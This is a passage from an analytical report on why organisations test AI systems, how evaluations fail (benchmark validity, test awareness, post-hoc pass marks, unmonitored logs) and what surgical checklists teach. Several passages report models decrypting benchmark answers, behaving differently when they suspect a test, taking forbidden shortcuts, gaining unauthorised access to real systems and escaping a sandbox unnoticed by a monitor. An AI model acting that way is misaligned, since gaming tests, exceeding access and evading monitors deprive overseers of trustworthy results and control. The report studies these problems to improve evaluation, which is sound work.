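If testing became much cheaper, we would expect deployers to run many more tests that can stop a launch under the cost explanation, but not under the institutional one. The difference would not be sharp, though. A delay can cost more than the test, so some deployers that care only about cost would still avoid such tests. Deployers that want legitimacy might also run more tests of other kinds if outsiders ask to see them.

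Existing evidence slightly favours convenience over legitimacy as the explanation. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational company with more than 50 business units. Its staff were more likely to use responsible-AI tools built into software they already used. Convenience presumably matters more here than legitimacy, since being easy to reach doesn't make a tool more impressive to outsiders. Staff also didn't know which measures suited their system, a problem that more convenient software would not solve.

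The growth of testing in hospitals is harder to interpret. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Testing may have become easier, or hospitals may have started to feel that others expected it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the new tests ever led a hospital to change or reject a model.

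If outsiders stopped watching, a deployer that logs for its own use would keep logging, while one that logs for show would stop maintaining its dashboards. The start-up's engineers would almost certainly have kept Langfuse, because they wanted it for debugging, but they would probably have let the architecture diagrams go out of date. So both explanations may be right about the same company, with cost and usefulness explaining its logs and outside expectations explaining its paperwork.

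A survey could check this on a larger scale by comparing internal agents with customer-facing ones. Pan and colleagues found that 52% of the deployed agents in their survey mainly served a company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. If companies log both kinds equally thoroughly, concern for appearances can't be the main reason for logging. The comparison would be less useful for tests, because an error that reaches only employees usually does less damage, so even a company that cared only about cost would test its internal agents less.

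Deng and colleagues found that staff often use the threat of regulation to persuade managers to pay for responsible-AI work, and that customer interest also helps. These managers may want to look responsible, or they may want to avoid a fine and win a sale, so their response isn't clear evidence of a search for legitimacy. Better evidence would come from how companies respond to an audience that can praise them but can't punish them or buy from them.

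The explanations differ most over what a deployer does when a test finds a fault. A deployer that weighs costs will repair the fault if the repair is cheaper than the losses it expects from the fault, and will otherwise launch anyway. It should do this whether or not outsiders know the result. A deployer that mainly wants legitimacy will repair faults that might become public and be tempted to hide the rest, perhaps by making the next test easier.

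Some evidence suggests that people find evaluation threatening. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues noticed that staff could become defensive if a review seemed meant to find out what they had done wrong, and spoke more openly when the researchers presented it as a chance to learn. This is what Meyer and Rowan would expect. But an employee who fears blame isn't necessarily protecting the company's reputation, and may be just as defensive about a review that no outsider will see.

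Inaction after a bad result can also have an innocent explanation. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected plenty of test results but didn't know how to act on them, a problem they call the *results-actionability gap*. A false answer about floods might come from badly written instructions, a search step that retrieves the wrong document, or the model itself. A team that can't tell which of these caused the error doesn't know what to fix, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish it from a team that never intended to fix anything.

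Researchers could avoid this problem by studying faults with a known and cheap repair. Suppose an insurer's chatbot gives wrong answers about floods because someone left last year's policy document in its database. Replacing the document takes a few minutes. An insurer that knew this and left the old document in place could not give cost as the reason, although the claims department might have assumed that IT had already replaced it.

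## When testing itself becomes a formality

An insurer's chatbot that works from last year's policy document will pass every test question if the questions cover only clauses that have not changed. The insurer will have carried out its testing policy in full and still missed the fault, an example of means–ends decoupling. More evaluation does not necessarily mean more verification. A test may measure the wrong thing, or its result may not hold where the deployer uses the system. The system may behave differently under test, or the tester may decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. Any of these can happen even when people are trying to do the job well.

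### Benchmarks that measure something else

A *benchmark* is a set of test tasks and a scoring method that people use to compare models. Its *construct validity* is the degree to which its scores support claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed to know whether a questionnaire measured something like personality.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness".

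A benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue the point, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are bad. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But it gives examples of what can go wrong, such as a maths exam for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger ones.

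*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked both general capability and the amount of computing power used in training. A vendor could therefore build a bigger model, get a better "safety" score and advertise progress on safety without having worked on it. That result is two years old, and models have changed a great deal since. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) takes up the same problem, examining 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, meaning whether a benchmark's scores agree with tests of similar qualities and not with tests of different ones.

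Safetywashing matters less to a deployer than to someone judging the vendor's research. If a bigger model gives fewer wrong answers about floods, the insurer's customers benefit whatever the reason. But the insurer may take a high safety score as extra reassurance about a model it already knows is capable, when the score may add very little.

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which took a different skill from the one BrowseComp was meant to measure.

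Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling of test items, and a held-out set that nobody uses during development. The insurer could draw 3,000 questions at random from its customers' conversations and hold back 1,000 of them. Its engineers would adjust the chatbot using the other 2,000, and only the held-out questions would count towards the launch decision. By the rule of three, 1,000 answers without a failure would support a failure rate under 0.3%. That is weaker than the 0.1% that 3,000 would support, but the engineers couldn't have tuned the chatbot to the held-out questions.

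### Epic's sepsis model

Even a valid test result may hold only where the test was run. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, an outside study gave it an accuracy score of 0.63, far below its advertised performance. Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

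*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions several possible reasons why Epic's results differed from other people's. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model could get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already suspected. Another is that the comparison used labels that did not reflect a clinical definition of sepsis.

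Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. This time the vendor's figures held up when Wong and colleagues later studied 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, where the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84.

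The four systems still differed in ways that matter to anyone using the model:

| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

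If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even with its own threshold, it would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients to find about 25 of the 41 with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, which is why the last row is included. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The accuracy score of 0.82 does not cover those patients, who made up nearly a third of Michigan's cases.

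Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. All four health systems had tuned it to their own patients beforehand, so the study can't separate the benefit of tuning from the benefit of the new design.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. Switching takes staff time, and the old version scored 0.84 at one of the four systems, so a hospital that had checked it locally and got a similar result would have a decent reason to keep it. A hospital that had never checked would not have that reason, and may be keeping a discredited tool because having a sepsis alert looks responsible, which would fit institutional theory.

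### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often finds that a model has noticed it may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

At worst, this could make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test questions and never fails on those, but fails on the rest at its real-world rate $p$. Its failure rate in the test is then $(1-a)p$, and $n$ clean tests show only that

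$$p < \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

If $a$ is 0.96, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate under 2.5% instead of under 0.1%. For the insurer, that means up to 2,500 bad answers a month instead of up to 100.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves differently every time it suspects a test, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. A model that was equally suspicious of real customers would treat them just as it treats testers, so the test results would still reflect its behaviour in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), four earlier models did little better than chance when asked to tell AISI's tests from real use, though newer models may do better.

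There is less evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour, and it is mixed. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. In another post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect.

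OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted results in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a system look worse than it is, and a deployer might reject a good system because the model mistook the test's purpose.

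One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders looked for misbehaviour in the replies, and after the release the researchers applied the same measure to live traffic. Signs of test awareness were about as common in the simulated conversations as in real use, and far less common than in traditional tests.

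When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, on the types that both methods covered. But its estimates of the rate itself could be badly wrong. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, especially in the tools that the model could use.

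Outside researchers can rarely run such a test on private data because, as OpenAI points out, AI companies usually can't share their users' conversations. A deployer already has its own customers' conversations, so when the vendor updates the model, the insurer can run last month's questions through the new version before customers use it. Claims staff would still have to agree on the right answers, but they wouldn't have to guess what customers ask.

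### Choosing the pass mark afterwards

Suppose the chatbot gives six wrong answers to 3,000 questions. The team decides that two of the questions were unclear, two were outside the chatbot's purpose, and two errors in 3,000 is acceptable. Each decision might be reasonable. But nobody checked whether any of the 2,994 questions it got right were also unclear, or decided how many errors would be acceptable before seeing the result.

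Restarting a test after a failure has a similar effect. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 questions without an error. If the team can blame the questions and write a new set, up to five sets in all, the chatbot's chance of passing at least one rises to about 22%. A report that mentions only the last set looks the same as a report of a genuine pass.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, leaves the tester even more freedom. Kaur explains that the measured rate of harm depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat being tested and the sampling, as well as on the model, so the rate can change even when the model stays the same. A high success rate also does not show that an attack is a good test. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems but also on 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt is only weak evidence of safety.

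Kaur proposes calculating what a test could prove before running it, and compares this with medicine. In early drug approvals, a lack of observed harm in small trials counted as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine adopted trials that were large enough for their purpose and registered in advance.

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses for their study. The first was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The results didn't support this, because many rates had barely changed. Without the registration, readers might have seen only the 92%. The procedure wasn't perfect, since the team updated its method after the model's release, but it fixed its predictions before looking at the live results.

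Release thresholds raise the same problem with more at stake. AI companies set levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and sometimes revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two updated thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A threshold that a company can revise at any time is a weaker commitment than one fixed before the test, but a revision alone isn't evidence that the company changed the threshold to suit its results. The old wording may have been vague or out of date, and Anthropic disclosed the changes. The company could restore most of the commitment's value by scoring the same model against both the old and new thresholds.

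The choice of what to test can matter as much as the pass mark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests of that version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and would like more access, so it has an interest in the argument, but the limit is real. Likewise, a clean test of the insurer's public chatbot does not rule out problems in an earlier version that the claims department has used for months to draft letters.

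The insurer could address much of this by writing a single page before the test. It would state which version of the chatbot and which topics the test covers, how many serious errors are acceptable, who decides whether a question is unfair, and what happens if the chatbot fails. Staff should judge disputed questions without seeing the chatbot's answers. They could still change the rules later, but they would have to leave the old ones on the page.

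### Using logs to check the tests

Some faults in a test show up only in a record of what happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests, built for Anthropic by a partner, in which a configuration error gave Claude models internet access they were not supposed to have. In four incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of these by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant records, and the fourth came to light later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

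The insurer's simplest check is to compare the test with live results. If the test suggests a failure rate of 0.2%, claims staff who read 1,500 random live conversations should find about three bad answers. At that rate, the chance of finding eight or more is about 1%. The insurer could decide in advance that eight or more bad answers will prompt a review of the test. The test may have left out things customers ask about, or the vendor may have changed the model since.

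Organisations can also turn failures in live use into new tests. OpenAI did this after a series of incidents led it to pause internal use of a model. It reports that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in live use. That kind of improvement is the most direct evidence that a test measures the right thing, although here the evidence comes from the company that built both the tests and the model.

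Data from live use can mislead too. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin (2026) uses the example of self-driving cars, whose operators report crashes and "disengagements". Those reports are useful, but they don't by themselves show which car is safer, because companies drive in different places and record different events. Similarly, two insurers couldn't compare their chatbots by counting complaints if one chatbot answers questions about flood claims and the other mostly gives out opening hours.

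Monitors therefore need testing as well. AISI ran an experiment in which models tried to escape a sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

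AISI checked another of its monitors, which looks for cheating during tests, against examples people had identified by hand. This gave an estimate of how much the monitor missed, and AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures. The insurer could do the same with its reviewers by slipping 20 known bad answers into the conversations they read each month. If they caught only ten, those conversations probably contained about six real bad answers, rather than the three the reviewers found.

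## What surgical checklists achieved when hospitals had to use them

Researchers can find out whether a safety measure works more easily in surgery than in AI, because hospitals already record which patients die. A surgical checklist is at least as visible as a dashboard. It hangs on the operating-room wall, managers can report how often staff complete it, and patients find it reassuring. Some hospitals have adopted checklists by choice and others because a government required them, and researchers have compared their patients' outcomes.

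### The pilot in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are about a particular step, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Others make people talk to each other, such as having everyone give their name and role, or having the surgeon describe what might go wrong.

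Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Falls that large would very rarely happen by chance.

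Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local investigator in charge of the project, management support and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the investigator learned where the hospital had been falling short. Staff then adapted the checklist to their own routines. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics, because patients on the wards often got them late.

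Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether each patient received six of the safety steps. The share who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so more than 40% of patients still missed at least one. Four of the hospitals show how loosely the steps and the results were connected:

| Hospital | All six steps, before and after | Antibiotics given correctly | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
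| Site 1 | 94% → 94% | 98% → 97% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 30% → 96% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| Site 6 | 1% → 18% | 25% → 51% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| Site 7 | 47% → 92% | 43% → 92% | 12.4% → 8.0% |

At site 5, staff began giving antibiotics on time, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The share of patients who received all six steps did not reflect this improvement. It was zero in both periods because staff hardly ever did the required airway check. Complications at the other seven hospitals also fell, from about 10% to 7%.

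The 40% fall in complications at Site 1 is harder to explain, because staff there were already doing nearly all the steps. The new briefings may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how often they took place. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but that doesn't rule this out, because the surgical team filled in the data sheets when there was no observer and so knew about the study either way.

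The fall in deaths also rests on small numbers, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after it.

### Ontario requires it

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Six months later, the national accreditation body made checklists a required practice. David Urbach and colleagues asked every acute-care hospital in the province when it had adopted one, and compared patients in the three months before that date with patients in the three months after. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) covers 101 hospitals, with 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

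No single hospital had a significant fall in deaths either, but that means little. The average hospital did about 1,080 operations in three months, and about eight deaths would be expected from that many. With so few deaths, only a very large change could be detected.

The province-wide result is more informative, but it is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it doesn't show that the checklist had no effect. By my rough calculation, a study of this size had only about an even chance of detecting a true 10% reduction, which would have saved about 75 lives in three months. The result does rule out anything like the pilot's halving of deaths, as well as a fall in complications of much more than 10%, compared with 36% in the pilot.

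### Ticking the boxes

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the most likely explanation was that Ontario's surgical teams had not really used the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) note in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that nearly all of the province's 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in early 2013, and that the lowest reported 91.6%. Observers of operations elsewhere had found much lower compliance. Leape's examples, given in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, were a British study in which teams completed the checks before surgery in 55% of operations and the checks after it in 9%, and a Dutch study that found full compliance in 39%.

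Ontario's figures came from a designated coordinator in the operating room, often a nurse, who decided whether the team had completed the checklist. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said that nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead.

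Staff had ordinary reasons to skip the checks. Nurses had more paperwork, surgeons worried about delays, and some nurses were reluctant to lead a discussion with surgeons who rolled their eyes. Staff seldom faced consequences for leaving items out. The explanation based on incentives therefore accounts well for the skipped checks, but institutional theory better explains why staff ticked the boxes anyway, since managers and the public saw only the record.

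The interviews can't show how common this was. Gagliardi and colleagues invited 913 people to take part, and those who agreed may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Studies that compare the record with direct observation are better evidence:

- At one Australian hospital, the patients' notes showed 100% compliance. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, watched operations there and found 3.5%.
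- Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a hospital study in which staff reported 97.6% compliance and audio recordings showed 73.6%.
- Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

Part of the difference comes from what people count. A nurse who ticks "checklist used" after the team has covered most of the items isn't exactly lying, but an observer who requires every item will mark that operation as non-compliant. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases but varied widely in how much of it they completed. A record with a line for each item can show which items teams skipped.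 In *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital in 2025, the paperwork showed that team members had introduced themselves in only 22 of 101 operations.

Hospitals can get staff to use the checklist properly. Observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63% after the Australian hospital replaced its paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and changed the process in response to their complaints. ECRI (2014), a US patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital where compliance rose from 30% to 96% in two years. The hospital had at first assumed that surgeons would lead the checks, but hadn't told them so. It then made clear what it expected of staff, who helped to customise the checklist. Gagliardi and colleagues cite another project in which each member of the team led the part closest to their own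 job. Completion rose from 54% to 97% and was still that high 18 months later. These figures measure how well staff used the checklist, so they don't show whether patients did better.

### Other explanations for Ontario

Critics also blamed a lack of training and local support. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Leape noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version without changes, which he took to mean that staff had never met to adapt it. But the people whom Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed had mostly changed their checklists a great deal, often to fit what they already did, and some of the changes removed the conversations that the checklist was supposed to start. Whether a hospital changes its checklist probably matters less than whether the changes make the checks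 easier to do or easier to avoid.

The evidence on training also conflicts. According to the Hospitalist, 97 of Ontario's hospitals reported using a special programme or training to introduce the checklist. But many of those interviewed remembered a memo or a letter and very little training. Both accounts may be true, because a hospital can describe a single lunchtime talk as an educational programme.

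Leape also argued that three months was too short for an effect to appear, even if every hospital had used the checklist fully. This is hard to reconcile with the pilot's findings, because the pilot began collecting results in the first week of use and finished within three months at most sites. However, a hospital with a full-time project team might improve faster than one that had only received a letter.

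Urbach and colleagues thought their critics were too quick to blame the hospitals, and suggested that the pilot had exaggerated the checklist's benefit. Deaths in the pilot fell by more than earlier research would predict from the combined effect of the individual steps, and earlier estimates suggested that far fewer than half of surgical deaths were preventable even with perfect care. Some of the steps had also been standard in North America for decades, so a checklist could add little there.

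They made another criticism that doesn't apply to the pilot. Staff tend to use the checklist on low-risk patients and skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die. A study that counts only patients with completed checklists will therefore make the checklist look more effective than it is. But Haynes and colleagues enrolled every eligible patient in the chosen operating rooms, whether or not the team had completed the checks.

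Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was 0.71%, compared with 0.8% in the pilot hospitals after they introduced theirs, and its complication rate was little more than half the pilot hospitals' later rate. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies recorded complications differently and included different operations. Still, the pilot's fall in deaths was clearest in hospitals in poorer countries. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

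I think the pilot's estimate was almost certainly too high for a place like Ontario, and that many of Ontario's teams were also marking checks as done without doing them properly. We can't tell from the Ontario study how much each explains its result, because nobody watched the operations.

### Scotland and later studies

Surgical deaths did fall in Scotland, where hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national patient-safety programme. A 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues used national records covering many years, which avoids the problem of a short window. Deaths after surgery fell faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before, and patients who didn't have surgery saw no similar improvement.

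That comparison makes it less likely that Scottish hospitals were simply getting better at everything. But the national programme included other measures, some of which also affected surgical patients, so the study is good evidence for the programme as a whole and weaker evidence for the checklist by itself. Ontario required hospitals to report, while Scotland also gave the staff who had to do the work years of organised help.

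In *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, the International Surgical Outcomes Study group compared patients whose teams had used a checklist with patients whose teams had not, and combined the results with those of earlier studies. Patients whose teams had used one were less likely to die. The study included only planned operations, so it excluded the emergencies in which staff most often skip the checks. But hospitals that use checklists may also have more nurses or better intensive care, which could explain some of the difference in deaths.

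### Michigan and England

Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported a more dramatic success in 2006, with a different checklist. Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. The project covered 108 intensive-care units in Michigan. The Incidental Economist reports that the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. It also reports that the median fell from 2.7 to zero after three months, which means at least half of the units had no infections.

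The checklist was one of several changes. Staff learned how to prevent infections, and each unit had a cart with everything needed to insert a catheter cleanly. If a clinician skipped a step, a colleague stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. On their daily rounds, staff discussed whether each patient with a catheter still needed it. Every unit also received a monthly count of its infections and a quarterly infection rate.

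Michigan's staff could therefore see whether the checklist was working. Ontario's public reports gave the percentage of operations with a completed checklist, so a hospital could score 100% every year without learning whether its patients were any safer. Michigan also gave someone in the room the authority to act on a missed step. Canadian nurses interviewed by Gagliardi and colleagues had to lead the checks, but some found it hard to challenge a surgeon who refused to take part.

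England then tried to repeat the result in a national programme called Matching Michigan. Infection rates fell there too, but they were also falling in units that had not yet joined, so most of the fall probably had other causes, such as earlier national campaigns against hospital infections. Researchers led by Mary Dixon-Woods, who spent time in the units, found that the programme changed practice a great deal in a few places but made little difference in many others. Staff often saw it as another demand from above to fix a problem they thought they had already dealt with.

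Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found that units counted infections differently. Some took more blood samples than others, and staff disagreed about whether a catheter had caused an infection. A unit that checks more thoroughly will find more infections and appear more dangerous. So outcome data can mislead almost as badly as ticked boxes if each unit applies its own definition.

England's experience suggests that some of the fall in infections in Michigan may have been part of a wider trend. Michigan had no units waiting to join that could be used for comparison, so there is no way to tell how far infections would have fallen anyway. Still, a fall of more than 80% in 18 months is too large to dismiss.

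### Better practice without better outcomes

Two large trials tested checklists more rigorously, by assigning them at random. The BetterBirth trial took place in Uttar Pradesh, a poor and populous state in northern India. Researchers randomly chose half of a group of birth facilities to receive the WHO's childbirth checklist and months of visits from coaches who helped staff use it. Observers watched births at some facilities, so the results on practice didn't depend on paperwork. Birth attendants with coaching carried out many more of the recommended steps, such as washing their hands, although some of the improvement faded after the coaches left. But deaths of mothers and babies, and serious complications in mothers, were about as common as at the facilities without the programme.

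In Brazil, researchers randomly assigned intensive-care units to use a checklist on their daily rounds, set goals for each patient and have someone remind the doctors of anything not yet done. Several aspects of care improved. For example, doctors kept fewer patients under heavy sedation and used gentler ventilator settings more often. Staff also rated the teamwork in their units more highly, but patients were no less likely to die in hospital.

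These trials had what critics said was missing in Ontario, including training, local support and evidence that staff had changed what they did. Poor implementation is therefore a less convincing explanation for the trials' results, though staff in both still left out many steps.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the disappointment. Suppose that a step reduces a patient's risk of death by 20%, and that a checklist raises the share of patients who receive it from 60% to 80%. If $r$ is the risk without the step, the average risk falls from

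$$0.6(0.8r)+0.4r=0.88r \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8(0.8r)+0.2r=0.84r.$$

That large improvement in the use of a very effective step produces a fall of only about 4.5%, which even a big trial could easily miss.

A checklist also can't make up for missing staff or supplies. It may help a birth attendant recognise dangerous bleeding sooner, but the mother still needs blood and a surgeon, and either may be hours away.

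### Sorting the failures

To tell whether a checklist failed because staff didn't carry it out (policy–practice decoupling) or because it didn't work (means–ends decoupling), someone has to observe both the work and the results:

| Case | Did staff change what they did? | Did patients do better? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO pilot | Partly | Yes | None, though the estimate is probably too high |
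| Ontario | Nobody observed | No clear change | Unknown |
| Australian hospital before coaching | Hardly at all | Not measured | Policy–practice |
| Scotland | Not observed in the national records | Yes | None apparent |
| Michigan | Probably | Yes | None apparent |
| England | In some units | Yes, but also in units still waiting to join | Policy–practice in some units |
| BetterBirth | Yes, partly | No | Means–ends |
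| Brazil | Yes, partly | No | Means–ends |

Ontario is the most famous case of a checklist that failed, and the hardest to classify. It belongs with the Australian hospital if Leape was right, and with India and Brazil if Urbach and colleagues were right. Coaching would help in the first case but might be wasted in the second.

The trials in India and Brazil fit means–ends decoupling only loosely, because their organisers did what this report calls verification. They measured the outcomes and published the disappointing results.

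### What carries over to AI

Completion rates are poor evidence when the people reporting them would have to explain a low rate. If the insurer requires a reviewer to read 1,500 of the chatbot's conversations each month and tick a box for each, the board would learn about as little from a report of 100% as it would from the Australian hospital's notes. But checking is easier for the insurer than it was for the hospital, which had to send people to watch operations. The review software can record when the reviewer opened each conversation and for how long, so the insurer could see if the reviewer had marked 300 conversations as read in ten minutes, which is too fast to have read them.

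Michigan's combination of reporting outcomes to staff and giving them the authority to act should carry over as well. The insurer would tell the claims team each month how many harmful answers the chatbot gave, and let any member switch off a topic without waiting for a committee. England's trouble with counting infections shows why teams would need a shared definition of a harmful answer. If one team counts an incomplete answer as harmful and another doesn't, the team with the stricter definition will seem to have the worse chatbot.

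Other features of surgery don't carry over to AI. A guardrail runs automatically on every answer, so nobody can record the check without doing it, and the Australian hospital's problem doesn't arise until a person has to act on an alert. Research also supports the steps on a surgical checklist. Haynes and colleagues cite studies in which giving antibiotics at the right time cut surgical wound infections by 33% to 88%. An AI policy may instead ask staff to confirm that they have "considered fairness" or "assessed the risks", and I know of no comparable evidence that either confirmation prevents harm. I therefore expect means–ends failures to be more common in AI than in surgery.

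The insurer's outcomes are also harder to see than a hospital's. A hospital knows within 30 days whether most of its surgical patients have survived. The insurer may not learn for years that a customer relied on a wrong answer about floods, and with perhaps 12 serious losses a year, it couldn't tell whether a fall in losses came from better safety or from luck. It would do better to count harmful answers, which directly cause the losses and are much more common.

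AI deployers can run experiments much more easily than hospitals can. Haynes and colleagues couldn't randomly assign the checklist to some operating rooms and not others, because staff would have carried the new habits between rooms. Adding a guardrail to one chatbot doesn't change how another behaves, so the insurer could randomly assign each conversation to a chatbot with the new guardrail or one without it.

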